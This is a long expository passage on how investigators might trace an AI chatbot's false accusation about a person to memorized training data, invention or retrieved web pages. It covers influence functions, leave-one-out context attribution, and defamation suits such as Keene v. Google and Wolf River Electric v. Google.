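Probes trained on one model's text also worked almost as well on text from other models, usually losing 0.02 to 0.04 in AUC. *Grounding Probes* (2026) likewise detects errors from the hidden states of a separate "observer" model that reads the finished text. This approach can test answers from closed systems such as ChatGPT. It can detect that an accusation looks unsupported, but this is not evidence of what ChatGPT trained on, because the observer has no record of how ChatGPT produced its answer.

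Signals may also fail on new kinds of data. Probes that Obeso and colleagues trained only on short answers scored about 0.10 lower on long answers than probes trained on long ones. In *What are Models Thinking about?*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured models' attention to earlier text. This measure separated faithful from hallucinated output in news summaries, but the two overlapped on a set of factual questions. An expert would therefore have to validate a probe on accusations of known origin against private people.

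### Asking the model for its source

ChatGPT will usually give an explanation when a user asks where it got an accusation. It generates the explanation in the same way as the accusation, and an ordinary model has no index of its training documents to consult.

Models can even lose track of who supplied a word in the current conversation. Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026), in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, tested six open models on word pairs in which either the user supplied the second word or the model made it up. The models always recognized their own words when asked immediately, but when asked after a whole series of pairs, they correctly identified only 48 percent of their own words and 66 percent of the user's. Without feedback on their answers, the figure for their own words fell to 38 percent, so they attributed most of their own inventions to the user. A chatbot's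 statement that "you told me this earlier" is therefore poor evidence, and the chat record is a much better source.

Some of these reports do have a basis in what happened inside the model. *Context or Knowledge* (2026) asked models whether an answer came from a supplied document or from their own knowledge. Altering certain values the models computed while processing the question and answer could change which source they named. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) checks such reports by removing the outside information and seeing whether the answer changes. It also explores training models to report their reliance on that information more accurately. But both studies distinguish supplied information from everything else, so an answer that a model attributes to its own knowledge could still come from a memorized document or be invented.

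*Who Put the I in AI?* (Šekrst, 2026) sets two conditions for treating a model's statements about its own mind as evidence. The words must refer to the thing they seem to describe, and that thing must have caused the words. The same conditions are useful for judging the sources a model names. "I read this in a Bremen newspaper" is evidence only if it refers to a real article and some trace of that article led the model to name it. Otherwise, the model may have named a newspaper because people usually do when asked for a source. The same objection applies to the chatbot's supposed admissions in *Starbuck* about its own design.

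Asking the model whether its accusation is true doesn't help much more. *Can LLMs Detect Their Own Hallucinations?* (2025) found that models caught more false statements on subjects they knew more about. They are therefore likely to be worst at catching false accusations about private people.

Developers could get a more reliable answer by building source tracking into training. *DebugLM* (2026) attaches source tags to groups of training data so that the model learns to report which group an output came from. This method cannot be added to a finished model. It is unclear whether it would work with millions of separate sources, and a tag for "web forums" would not identify the post that accused Vörnhagen.

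### Inventions that never change

The hardest cases for all these tests are stable inventions, false claims that a model repeats with the same meaning every time. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) asked Llama 3 8B each question in a standard set ten times. For about 12 percent of its hallucinations, all ten answers were identical, so their semantic entropy was zero. *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations* (2026) argues that most internal tests miss such errors, as does repeated sampling. It proposes measuring gradients, which show how sensitive the model is to small changes. Even if this works, it detects errors without showing where they came from.

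If a model answers "ambidextrous" for everyone, a name-swap test will show that the answer has nothing to do with the person. Stable inventions are harder to detect when they are specific to a name. Suppose the model always describes Vörnhagen as an embezzler because her name resembles a real embezzler's. As with a memorized accusation, her name will rank high in the name-swap test, every answer will agree, and the internal signals may show a strong association.

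Suppose that a model gives ten identical answers for 80 percent of memorized accusations and 12 percent of invented ones. Ten identical answers would then have a likelihood ratio of about 6.7, enough to raise the probability that an accusation was memorized from 50 to 87 percent. But people are more likely to complain, and lawyers to take the case, if the chatbot keeps repeating the accusation. So the model will give ten identical answers for far more than 12 percent of the invented accusations that reach court. If every accusation in a group of lawsuits had already passed the ten-answer test, passing it again would barely change the odds.

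## Can influence functions name the source?

A model can repeat an invented accusation as consistently as a memorized one, so an investigator would like a method that traces the accusation to particular documents. Influence functions, the best-known attempt, score each training document by how much it contributed to an output, which gives a ranked list of possible sources. Controlled experiments suggest that the scores are informative. But the calculation ranks documents for any output, so even an invented accusation will have a top-ranked document.

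### From retraining to a formula

Suppose a chatbot accuses Ilse Vörnhagen, the fictional bookkeeper, of embezzlement, and the training corpus contains a forum post about her. We could test whether the post mattered by removing it, retraining the model on everything else, and measuring how much less probable the accusation becomes. Doing this for each of several hundred million documents is impractical. An influence function instead estimates the result from the model that has already been trained. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) explains the reasoning.

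Training looks for the weights that minimize the average loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts its training text. If one document counted slightly less in that average, the best weights would shift slightly, and calculus gives the direction and size of the shift without any retraining. A second step works out what the shift does to the loss on the accusation. Removing one document from a corpus of N documents then has this estimated effect:

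increase in loss on the accusation ≈ (1/N) × ∇L(accusation)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(document)

The loss on a text is its log-probability with the sign reversed, so an increase means that the accusation becomes less probable.

| Part of the formula | What it measures |
|---|---|
| ∇L(document), a gradient | For every weight, how the loss on the document would change if that weight increased slightly |
| ∇L(accusation) | The same for the accusation |
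| H⁻¹, the inverse of a matrix called the Hessian | How freely the weights can move before the average loss on the training data rises |

The result is large and positive if the same weight changes would improve the model's predictions of both texts and do little harm to its other predictions.

For example, a model with one weight could be trained to find the average of 100 numbers. The average is 10, and one of the numbers is 110. If the loss is half the squared error, the gradient for that number is 10 − 110 = −100, and the Hessian is 1. The formula estimates that removing the number would change the weight by −100/100 = −1, from 10 to 9. The exact average without it is 890/99, or about 8.99.

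### An accurate answer to a different question

The estimate is so accurate in this example because there is only one best weight and training has found it. A neural network has many sets of weights that are about equally good, and developers usually stop training before it reaches any of them. In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) compared the estimates with the results of retraining. The two agreed well for logistic regression, a simple statistical model, but poorly for neural networks.

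They traced most of the disagreement to three differences between the formula and real retraining. The formula starts from the finished weights, while retraining starts from scratch. In practice, the formula also includes a damping term that keeps the new weights close to the old ones. And if the model was not fully trained, retraining changes it in ways unrelated to the missing document. Errors in the mathematical approximation itself were at least ten times smaller for most networks.

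Bae and colleagues concluded that influence functions estimate fairly accurately how the finished model would change if someone adjusted it to fit one document less well while keeping its other predictions much as they were. That is useful for finding mislabelled training examples. But a court would more likely ask whether the model would have accused Vörnhagen if the post had not been in its training data, which influence functions don't estimate. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of models, still describes the original form of influence functions as performing poorly in practice.

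### What the calculation requires

The Hessian has a row and a column for every weight. For a model with 8 billion weights, that makes 64 quintillion entries, far too many to store, so every practical method uses a shortcut.

Grosse and colleagues applied a method called EK-FAC to models with up to 52 billion parameters. EK-FAC treats each layer of the network separately and replaces its part of the Hessian with a product of two much smaller matrices. It was about as accurate as older methods and much faster, but they could still search only a fraction of the pre-training data. They also analysed the pre-trained model, although the answers they studied came from a version with further training, so they would have missed an accusation learned in post-training.

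TRAK shrinks each gradient to a much shorter list of numbers by random projection. According to *TRAK* (2023), the user trains models or takes saved versions of one, computes the gradients, projects them and combines the results. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) proves that if the list is too short, the method may fail to distinguish influential documents from unrelated ones.

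TrackStar also compresses gradients, then scales them all to the same length so that long documents don't dominate the list. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) used it to search the entire training data of a model with 8 billion parameters, which consisted of 365 million web passages with 160 billion tokens. Storing 65,536 numbers per passage took up 87 terabytes.

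All three methods need the model's weights and the text of every document they score. Computing a gradient for each document takes roughly as much computation as training on the whole corpus once more. Ai2 could do this for OLMo and OpenAI for ChatGPT, but Holmen could not do it for either.

Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*, studied what an outsider can do without the model's weights. The outsider trains a substitute model on the same data and computes the scores from that. This worked reasonably well when the substitute had the same type of architecture, even at a different size. It failed when the architecture was different, even if the outsider could query the original model and train the substitute to imitate it. The researchers assumed that the outsider has the training data, so their approach doesn't help with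 ChatGPT.

They found that scores from models with no training were still informative. An untrained model has learned nothing from any document, so part of what these methods detect may be resemblance between texts rather than what a model learned from them.

### Stating a claim and influencing it

Chang and colleagues distinguished documents that state a fact from documents that make the model more likely to state it. These are often different documents, which matters a great deal for accusations.

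The researchers took 5,415 facts, such as the country where Carleton College is located, and tested several methods of finding their sources, using each method to pick ten passages per fact from the training data. An automated judge decided whether each passage supported the fact. To measure influence, the researchers trained the finished model for one more step on a single passage and recorded how much the probability of the correct answer rose, then averaged this over the ten passages.

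| Method | Facts with a supporting passage in the top ten | Average rise in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|
| BM25, which matches keywords | 84.5% | 0.83% |
| Gecko, which matches meaning | 82.6% | 0.54% |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | 2.11% |

BM25, which uses no information about the model, was much better than TrackStar at finding passages that state the fact, but TrackStar was better at finding passages that affect the answer. In a related test on Wikipedia sentences, TrackStar's choices raised the answer's probability by 0.90 percent, while sentences known to state the fact raised it by 0.52 percent.

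The influence test somewhat favours TrackStar, because a training step follows the gradient and TrackStar compares gradients. The test also measures what a passage would do to the finished model, which may differ from what the passage did during training. Still, many of the influential passages that don't state the fact are plausibly related to it, because they contain one of the two names involved, or part of one. To guess where Alemayehu Shumye died, for example, the model may draw on passages about other people called Alemayehu, a name that suggests Ethiopia. Other passages were plainly noise, such as an advertisement for a podcast about comics, which ranked first for the city where Cadillac was founded.

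Martin Bernklau's case shows why it matters whether a document influenced an accusation or stated it. If the court reports he wrote led Copilot to call him a criminal, they strongly influenced the accusation, but none of them accused him. A good influence method would rank them first, and anyone who assumed that the top-ranked documents were the source of the libel would blame his articles.

Reading a document settles whether it asserts the claim. Influence functions bear only on whether the document contributed.

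Retrieval methods also confuse documents that mention someone with documents that make the claim. In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) tested this with nine models that they further trained on 3,537 invented encyclopedia articles. For each article, they wrote an "anti-document", which keeps the name, the topic and much of the wording but removes or changes the facts needed for the answer. An article about Vörnhagen's acquittal would be an example. The best standard search method had a correct source in its top ten 37.3 percent of the time, on average over plain and deliberately disguised questions. A ranker trained to reject anti-documents reached 52.2 percent. Every answer in the collection had a source, so these figures don't show how the ranker behaves when no source exists.

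### Tests with a known source

Chang and colleagues could not be sure which passages had taught the model a fact. In *Under the Influence* (November 2026), Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues dealt with this by training small GPT-2-type models with and without the supporting text. They used facts that link two names, such as Warsaw and Poland.

For each fact, they removed every sentence that contained both names. If one of the names was fairly rare, they also removed sentences that mentioned it without the other. They then trained a second model on what remained and kept the facts that only the first model had learned. They knew the first model had learned these facts because of the removed text, and they checked whether influence methods would find that text among 5 million other sentences.

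Most of the ten sentences the methods ranked highest did not contain both names. At most 35 percent did in the models trained on Common Corpus, a collection of freely licensed text, and at most 26 percent did in the model trained on Wikipedia. With K-FAC, a simpler version of EK-FAC, 66 percent of the top ten in the Wikipedia model contained only one of the two names and 19 percent contained both. Some top-ranked sentences were only fragments, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23."

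Sentences with one name are not necessarily mistakes, because a model may learn that Paris is a common answer from thousands of sentences that never mention France. Averaged over many sentences, the scores were usually higher for the supporting text than for the rest, so the methods do detect some difference. But an investigator needs the right document near the top of a single list, and a higher average gives little assurance of that. Sindlinger and colleagues warn that relying on the scores could lead to "unwarranted blame".

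Their models were far smaller than a commercial chatbot, and they trained each one only once. Results may be better with larger models, since Chang and colleagues found that the passages TrackStar selected matched the supporting passages more often as model size and training time increased. But Sindlinger and colleagues cite an earlier study of models with 7 and 35 billion parameters, in which the top 500 documents included a supporting one in only 30 to 55 percent of cases.

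### Copies, look-alikes and diluted evidence

The Controlled Attribution Benchmark (CATT) helps explain these failures. Yu, Wang and colleagues introduced it in October 2026 in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on invented facts, such as the value a made-up function always returns, so the model could only have learned them from the documents they had written. They then changed one feature of the data at a time.

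They first varied how many differently worded documents stated each fact. For a fact stated in N documents, the score was the share of those documents that the method ranked in its top N. As N rose from 1 to 50, TRAK's score fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1, and EK-FAC's fell from 0.70 to 0.45. A model is most likely to memorize the kind of accusation that fifty websites repeat, so TRAK did worst in the case where an investigator would most need it.

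They then added documents that copied the form of the question but concerned an unrelated function. With these look-alikes in the data, TRAK found almost none of the right documents, however many there were, and EK-FAC also did worse. In a real corpus, reports of other embezzlement trials would be the look-alikes.

BM25 did well throughout because the names of the made-up functions appear nowhere else. It would have the same advantage with a surname as rare as Vörnhagen, but searching for an accusation against someone with a common name like Peter Müller would be much harder.

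Yu and colleagues then looked at the scores of individual tokens. The evidence sat in a few tokens of each document, and the usual practice of averaging over the whole document buried it. The standard loss, called cross-entropy, made matters worse because its gradient shrinks as the model becomes confident:

gradient of cross-entropy = (1 − p) × gradient of negative log-odds

Here, p is the probability the model gives the correct token. At p = 0.99, the factor is 0.01. If a model has learned an accusation so well that "embezzlement" is almost certain to follow her name, that word adds very little to the document's score.

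The fix was to use negative log-odds as the loss and count only the highest-scoring tokens in each document. Together, these changes raised the share of correct documents found by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method. One document moved from rank 582 out of 1,000 to first.

Part of this improvement carried over to another data set, where the researchers removed the top-ranked documents and retrained the model. Removing the documents TRAK originally chose lowered accuracy by 8 percent, and removing those it chose under the new loss lowered it by 40 percent. For EK-FAC, both changes together increased the drop from 30 to 46 percent. Selecting the top tokens mattered less on this data set. All the CATT answers were single tokens, but an accusation runs to a sentence or more. An investigator would have to decide how many tokens to count without knowing the right answer.

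### Inventions have top-ranked documents too

In all these accuracy tests, the researchers knew that a source existed, but in the Vörnhagen case that still has to be established. The formula scores every document for a given output, so one will rank highest even if the model invented the accusation. In that case, the top document may be a report on another embezzler, an article about charities in Bremen or a page about somebody called Ilse.

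Chang and colleagues came close to testing this when they used TrackStar to find which passages had influenced 1,592 of their model's answers that had been marked wrong. TrackStar returned ten passages for every question, but these included one that supported the model's answer for only 28.5 percent of the questions, and many of those answers turned out to be correct. For example, the model had called Ricky Gervais an actor where the answer key had "comedian", and he is both. Most of the other passages matched the answer only in part, which suggests that the model was guessing from fragments.

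Some of the remaining 71.5 percent may not have been inventions. TrackStar missed supporting passages for about half of the correct answers, so it may have missed some for the wrong ones too.

How widely influence is spread across training documents is a weak test of whether a claim was invented. The test would work if memorized claims depended on one or two documents and invented ones on thousands. Grosse and colleagues found that influence on typical outputs was spread over many sequences, though a few counted for much more than most. But an accusation that a model learned from fifty retellings would also have its influence spread out, while one it invented by recombining parts of a single trial report might have its influence concentrated in that report. A concentrated score is therefore little more than a reason to read the document closely.

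Influence functions can also miss a real source because of its word order. Grosse and colleagues found that a training text had a noticeable influence only if phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the answer. If someone asks who Ilse Vörnhagen is, a post beginning "Ilse Vörnhagen stole" could score highly, while a post stating that the woman who stole the money was Ilse Vörnhagen might score close to zero.

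### What to compare a score with

To interpret a high score, an investigator needs to know how high invented accusations score. The fictional people suggested as controls for the name-swap test could be used here too. The investigator would collect 199 accusations that the model invents about them and record the highest document score for each. If the highest score for the accusation against Vörnhagen exceeded all 199 of these, the conformal p-value would be 1/200, or 0.5 percent.

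This comparison is still too easy to pass if the corpus mentions Vörnhagen at all. No document mentions the fictional people, so an article about her work as an auditor could outscore everything on the fictional people's lists. A fairer comparison would add real people with rare names who appear in the corpus and whom the model accuses of things that no document alleges. Confirming that no document makes those accusations requires the corpus searches described earlier, which have gaps. None of the attribution studies discussed here ran such a comparison on accusations.

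Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, used a simpler baseline. They studied whole sentences written by small models, which they point out have no correct source to check against. For each method, they trained the model for one step on the ten documents the method ranked highest for a sentence, then measured how much the sentence's probability changed. They did the same with ten random documents. For sentences on encyclopedia topics, the average change was 8.8 percent with random documents, 8.9 percent with TrackStar's choices, and 57 percent with BM25's.

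This result is surprising because TrackStar did so well in the study by Chang and colleagues, who developed it. Berdoz and colleagues left out one of its corrections and used different models and questions. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) cites another benchmark in which no method was best at every task. An expert who reports influence scores should therefore show how the same method performs against random documents on the same model.

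Berdoz and colleagues propose a method that works in reverse. It adjusts the model slightly towards the generated sentence and slightly away from it, then looks for the training documents whose loss differs most between the two versions. The sets of ten documents it chose changed the sentence's probability by 77.7 percent. But the method ignores the direction of each change, so a document that made the sentence less probable can also rank highly. If the sentence is an accusation, that document could be a denial.

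### Would retraining settle it?

Influence functions approximate the effect of retraining the model without the suspect document. Even actual retraining isn't a final test, because its result depends on which documents the investigator removes.

If forty websites carried the accusation, removing one would change almost nothing, even if together they were the whole reason the model accused Vörnhagen. The investigator has to remove all of them, and any paraphrase the search missed stays in the data. Even thorough removal can leave a model with the right answer. When Sindlinger and colleagues removed the supporting sentences, the Common Corpus model lost only 52 facts and the Wikipedia model 261. Accuracy on the facts with enough support fell by just 3.7 and 3.2 percentage points, respectively. The models chose from a list of possible answers, which is easier to guess from than an open question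 about a person. But an accusation that survives retraining could still have been in the removed documents, because a model may be able to produce the same claim in more than one way.

If the accusation disappears when a model is retrained without certain documents, those documents contributed to it, but they may not have asserted it. A Copilot model retrained without Bernklau's articles might well stop accusing him, even if none of them made the accusation.

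Influence scores also depend partly on chance, since two training runs on the same data give different models. *f-INE* (2025) reports that the scores, and the documents selected using them, varied from run to run. It proposes treating influence as a statistical test that compares the scores with and without the document. *Small edits, large models* (2026), a study of how Wikipedia articles affect a model's values, repeated the analysis with five random orders and accepted a document's rank only if it recurred in a substantial share of them.

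Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) argue in *Distributional Training Data Attribution* that attribution should measure how a document changes the whole range of results over many training runs. Suppose an investigator trains 20 models with the post about Vörnhagen and 20 without it. If 14 models in the first group produce the accusation but only 3 in the second do, that is good evidence that the post makes the accusation more likely. But some models produce it without the post, and the experiment doesn't prove that the post was responsible in the particular model she is suing over.

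If the developer has kept the original starting weights and the order of the data, it can test that particular model by repeating the same run without the disputed documents, much as the KTH researchers did for one stage of training with their twin model. For a large commercial model, a complete second run would cost more than almost any defamation claim is worth.

### Newer methods

The most promising methods follow the training run instead of relying on the finished model. They therefore don't need the influence function formula's assumption that training has found the single best weights.

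MAGIC works backwards through every step of training and calculates exactly how a tiny change in each document's share would have altered the output. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) describes its predictions of the effect of removing documents as nearly perfect, provided that all the randomness in training is fixed. Each output requires a calculation that takes about as much computing as the training run. As *MAGIC* (2025) explains, the method predicts the behaviour of one specific model, which is harder than predicting the average over many runs and closer to what a lawsuit requires.

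Chen and colleagues tried to reduce the computation needed to study many outputs. They run each calculation on a mixture of outputs, then estimate the individual results from a limited number of mixtures. They tested this on an image classifier and on a 92-million-parameter language model trained on simple stories. A defamation case usually concerns one accusation, so a single run of MAGIC might be enough. A developer could more easily run it on a short stage of training, such as fine-tuning on example answers, than on all of pre-training.

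Approximate versions have also improved. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, found that earlier methods assumed a simpler training procedure than AdamW, the one developers use. They corrected this and compared the estimates with the real effect of leaving a document out of one training step. The correlation rose from 0.37–0.48 to 0.73–0.84 for GPT-2, and from 0.16–0.33 to 0.28–0.67 for a Llama model with about a billion parameters. The estimates were best when training changed the weights in small steps.

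*STRIDE* (2026) tested attribution on pre-trained models with up to 1.38 billion parameters. The researchers trained on 256 subsets of the data to measure the actual effect of removing data. Their method predicted the results better than earlier methods did, and it ran more than ten times as fast as the best earlier method.

In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) address the tendency of these methods to pick documents that merely share words with the output. They replace the output with a pattern in the model's internal states that represents a general trait, such as malice, and look for the training examples that strengthen that pattern. This matched or outperformed ordinary influence functions at finding the fine-tuning examples that made a model behave badly. A simplified version took 57 seconds for 1,000 examples, compared with 1,161 seconds for influence functions.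 The method could help a developer find out why its model tends to accuse people of crimes, but a general trait is too broad to trace a single accusation against Vörnhagen to its source.

A developer could combine a keyword search with one run of MAGIC. Reading the search results carefully would identify the documents that actually accuse her. MAGIC's estimates can be added up, so the developer could sum the scores of all forty copies to estimate how much less probable the accusation would be without any of them. If the sum were close to zero, those documents would probably not explain the accusation, even though they make the same claim.

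## Did the claim come from a page the system had just read?

All the attribution methods described so far look for a source in the training data. Many recent accusations may have no source there, because the system searched the web before it answered. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above its ordinary search results, work this way, and Copilot did too when it accused Martin Bernklau. If one of the fetched pages contained the accusation, the model need not have memorized or invented anything. This is the easiest origin for a company to check, provided it kept a record of what the model received.

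### What the system can record

A system with retrieval turns the user's question into one or more search queries, fetches pages, and cuts passages out of them. It places those passages before the model together with the developer's instructions, and it attaches links to the finished answer. The operator can store the data from every step:

| Record | What it can show | What an investigator loses without it |
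|---|---|---|
| The user's words, earlier messages and stored memories | Whether the user supplied the accusation | Any way to tell a leading question from a neutral one |
| The search queries the system wrote | Whether the system itself added a word such as "fraud" | The reason it fetched those pages |
| The passages the model received, with the time | Whether any of them made the accusation | The text itself, if the page has since changed |
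| The links in the answer | Which pages the answer credited | A list of pages to start from |
| The model version, instructions and settings | What to run again | Any assurance that a rerun tests the same system |

The passages the system read matter most. A web address is a poor substitute for them, because the page may change, and the system may have used a stored copy from weeks earlier or only three paragraphs of a long article. The links in the answer don't replace the full list of fetched pages either, because a system can read ten pages and link to only four.

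### Comparing the answer with the pages

The first test is to check whether each statement in the answer appears in the passages the system read. In June 2026, The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* (2026) described the eighth and ninth American suits it had counted over AI output, which differed from most of the others. Earlier plaintiffs had complained of complete fabrication or, in *Battle v. Microsoft*, of a system that merged two unrelated documents about people with similar names. The new plaintiffs alleged that a summary exaggerated the allegations in a published document.

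An investigator who has the retrieved passages can usually tell how a claim arose. Suppose a chatbot with web search states that Ilse Vörnhagen, the fictional bookkeeper, was convicted of embezzlement. If a fetched page reports only that prosecutors charged her, the chatbot overstated the report. If one page mentions her and another reports a different bookkeeper's conviction, the chatbot combined the two. If no passage contains the accusation or its parts, it came from the user or the model, and the earlier tests for memorized and invented claims apply.

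Accuracy figures for search summaries don't show whether a claim came from a page the system had just read. Jetstream's *AI Advisory* summarizes a study that the start-up Oumi did for the New York Times, using 4,326 Google searches and a standard set of factual questions. In the study, AI Overviews were accurate 85 percent of the time in October 2025, running on Google's Gemini 2 model, and 91 percent in February 2026, on Gemini 3. But an answer can be correct even if the page it links to lacks the fact, or wrong because it repeats an error on that page. A court would want to know how often a cited page fails to support the statement attached to it. The lawsuits below include examples or alleged examples of that failure, but they don't show how often it happens.

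### *Keene v. Google*

James Keene, an author and television producer, pleaded guilty in 1997 to conspiracy to distribute drugs and received a ten-year sentence. In exchange for a pardon, he agreed to work as a prison informant for the FBI and help gather evidence against Larry Hall, a suspected serial killer. A court convicted Hall, and Keene had his own conviction expunged. The Apple TV series *Black Bird* tells the story.

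Keene alleges that at least four AI Overviews made false statements about him between 24 May and 27 June 2025. According to the court's ruling, quoted in Reason, three falsely described him as serving a life sentence. One of these added that the sentence was for murdering three women, and another placed him in a prison in Butner, North Carolina. The fourth stated that he had a drug trafficking conviction. The searches, "Jimmy Keene net worth" and "Is Jimmy Keene still alive", don't mention a crime, so their wording is an unlikely source of the claims.

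Keene says each Overview cited and linked to a Wikipedia page that contained none of the false statements. He complained to Google three times. He alleges that Google apologized each time and called the statements errors by its AI.

On 14 September 2026, Judge Thomas Durkin allowed the case to proceed over the three Overviews about a life sentence. Google had argued that readers could easily check the linked article. Durkin thought a citation discourages checking, because it suggests that the Overview summarizes facts on the cited page and that nobody needs to look further. He had to accept Keene's account at this stage, so the mismatch with Wikipedia is still an allegation.

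Anyone can check this allegation. Wikipedia keeps dated old versions of its articles, so an investigator can read what the page contained on 24 May 2025 and in the preceding weeks, including any vandalism that lasted only an hour. If no version mentions a life sentence for Keene, the statement did not come from that page, though it may have come from another page that the system fetched and did not link. The investigator should also check what the page said about Hall. If the system attached details about Hall to Keene, the claim is recombined, much as Bernklau's probably was. The court has made no finding on this.

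Keene filed an amended complaint on 14 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports that the complaint adds four Overviews from June to September of that year. The first, on 15 June, again falsely stated that he was serving life in Butner. The other three described drug or weapons offences in terms Keene disputes. He denies ever selling guns, facing a weapons charge or being a drug "kingpin". Google had not responded when Bot Mutiny reported the filing.

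Butner reappeared after about a year, by which time Google had moved AI Overviews to a newer model. Two models are unlikely to invent the same town independently. A shared source is more likely, either a page that the system fetched both times or text that both models trained on. By June 2026, however, the fetched pages could have included reports of Keene's own lawsuit, which repeat the false statement to describe it. The passages from the two dates would show whether this happened.

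The latest of the new statements, from 28 September, mentions a ten-year sentence, which Keene did receive, and a weapons conspiracy, which he denies. Part of the statement probably comes from a real account of his case. If so, the investigator would have to find out whether that account also mentioned weapons.

### *Wolf River Electric v. Google*

In September 2024, employees of Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar contractor, found a Google AI Overview that falsely said the state's attorney general was suing the company over deceptive sales practices. The company had never faced a government lawsuit, according to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI generated claims*. Later that year, its sales staff noticed that customers were cancelling contracts. The company says some of them explained that they had read about a lawsuit on Google.

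There was a real lawsuit, but against other solar companies. Wolf River Electric's *Summons* (2025), which includes its complaint against Google, goes through the four pages that the Overview cited for its opening claim:

| Cited page | What Wolf River alleges about it |
|---|---|
| A *Minnesota Star Tribune* article about hidden fees | Reports no lawsuit by the attorney general against Wolf River |
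| A customer review on Angie's List | Mentions no such lawsuit, and is not a news report, although the Overview credited "recent news reports" |
| The attorney general's announcement of April 2022 | Lists ten parties to the real lawsuit and never mentions Wolf River |
| A KROC News article from the same day | Names the companies in the real lawsuit and never mentions Wolf River |

If this is accurate, the Overview took a real lawsuit from the last two pages and attached it to an uninvolved company. Wolf River's name could have come from the search itself or from a customer review that the Overview cited further down. On these facts, the system seems to have combined material from pages it had fetched moments earlier, although Wolf River says Google "fabricated" the claim.

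The search terms may have contributed. In Wolf River's complaint, the web address of the search that produced the first Overview contains the words "wolf river electric lawsuit". A system that looks for a lawsuit involving a solar company in Minnesota will naturally find the one the attorney general filed. Wolf River alleges that Google's autocomplete suggested such searches, including "Wolf River Electric sued by Attorney General". The Overview for that search dated the nonexistent lawsuit to March 2024, while others dated it to 2022, so they probably didn't all draw on a single false article.

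Google says its autocomplete suggestions reflect real searches. People who read the false claim and searched for more about it may therefore have helped keep the suggestions appearing, and each suggestion would have led other users to a new Overview. Only Google's search records could show whether this happened.

No court has ruled on any of this. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) reports that a federal judge returned the case to the Minnesota state courts in January 2026 because Google had moved it to federal court too late. Wolf River says it lost $24.7 million in 2024 alone, and that one customer ended a $150,000 contract even after Wolf River's chief executive had explained that the statements were false.

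A Munich court has ruled on a similar mismatch. PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation* reports that the court issued a preliminary injunction against Google on 28 May 2026 at the request of two publishers, which AI Overviews had falsely linked to scams and subscription traps. *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* (Moody, 2026) quotes a summary saying the court concluded that the system had confused the publishers with other companies and drawn connections that appeared in none of the linked sources. This conclusion carries more weight than a plaintiff's allegation, but the injunction is provisional, and MediaPost's *Google Challenges Court Ruling Of False AI-Generated Claims* (2026) reports that Google has contested the ruling.

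### Removing pages and running the answer again

Reading the passages shows whether they make the accusation. To find out whether they affected the answer, an investigator can remove a page, run the same question again and see what changes. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) gives the usual measure, known as leave-one-out. Applied to an accusation, it is:

score of a page = log p(accusation | question, all pages) − log p(accusation | question, all pages except this one)

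Removing a page from what the system reads and running it again is far easier than removing a document from the training data, because nobody has to retrain anything. Testing ten pages takes eleven runs, one with all the pages and one with each page left out. However, the same claim can be copied across several web pages, so the system may still repeat it after one of them is removed.

Suppose the system fetched three pages before it accused Vörnhagen: a report of another bookkeeper's trial, a forum post that accuses her, and a copy of that post on a second site. The results might be:

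| Pages given to the model | Log-probability of the accusation | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| All three | −6 | |
| Without the trial report | −6.2 | 0.2 |
| Without the forum post | −6.5 | 0.5 |
| Without the copy | −6.4 | 0.4 |
| Without the post and the copy | −19 | 13 |
| None | −20 | 14 |

Removing the forum post alone makes the accusation only about 1.6 times less probable, because the model can still read the copy, but removing both makes it about 440,000 times less probable. An expert who removed one page at a time would conclude that no page mattered much. The investigator should therefore read the pages first, group those that contain the same statement, and remove each group as a whole.

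*Cited but Unused* (2026) tested whether leave-one-out, the simple version, could separate claims that six models took from supplied text from claims that came from their own memory. It performed badly, with an AUC of 0.541 to 0.667. Removing all the supplied text at once did somewhat better, at 0.619 to 0.751. ContextCite, a well-known method that removes many random combinations of passages and fits a statistical model to the results, reached 0.507 on the one model tested, which is no better than chance. The paper's explanation is that a model that loses one source can produce the same claim from another, as in the Vörnhagen example, or from what it learned in training.

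The random combinations are meant to save computation. Ten pages can be combined in 1,024 ways, and *Cited but Unused* tried 64 random removals per claim. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) studies how many runs are needed to estimate every leave-one-out score at once. For a single accusation, computation is a minor concern, so the operator could run all 1,024 combinations.

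To turn the scores into a verdict, *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* adds up the positive ones and labels a page as a source if its share of the total is at least 1/k, where k is the number of pages. In the example, this rule correctly labels the post and its copy as sources and excludes the trial report. But it will always name a source if removing at least one page makes the accusation even slightly less probable. If the scores were 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03, far too small to matter, it would still name two. As with influence functions, an invented accusation would usually get a source too, so the investigator should look at the size of the drop in probability as well as the ranking.

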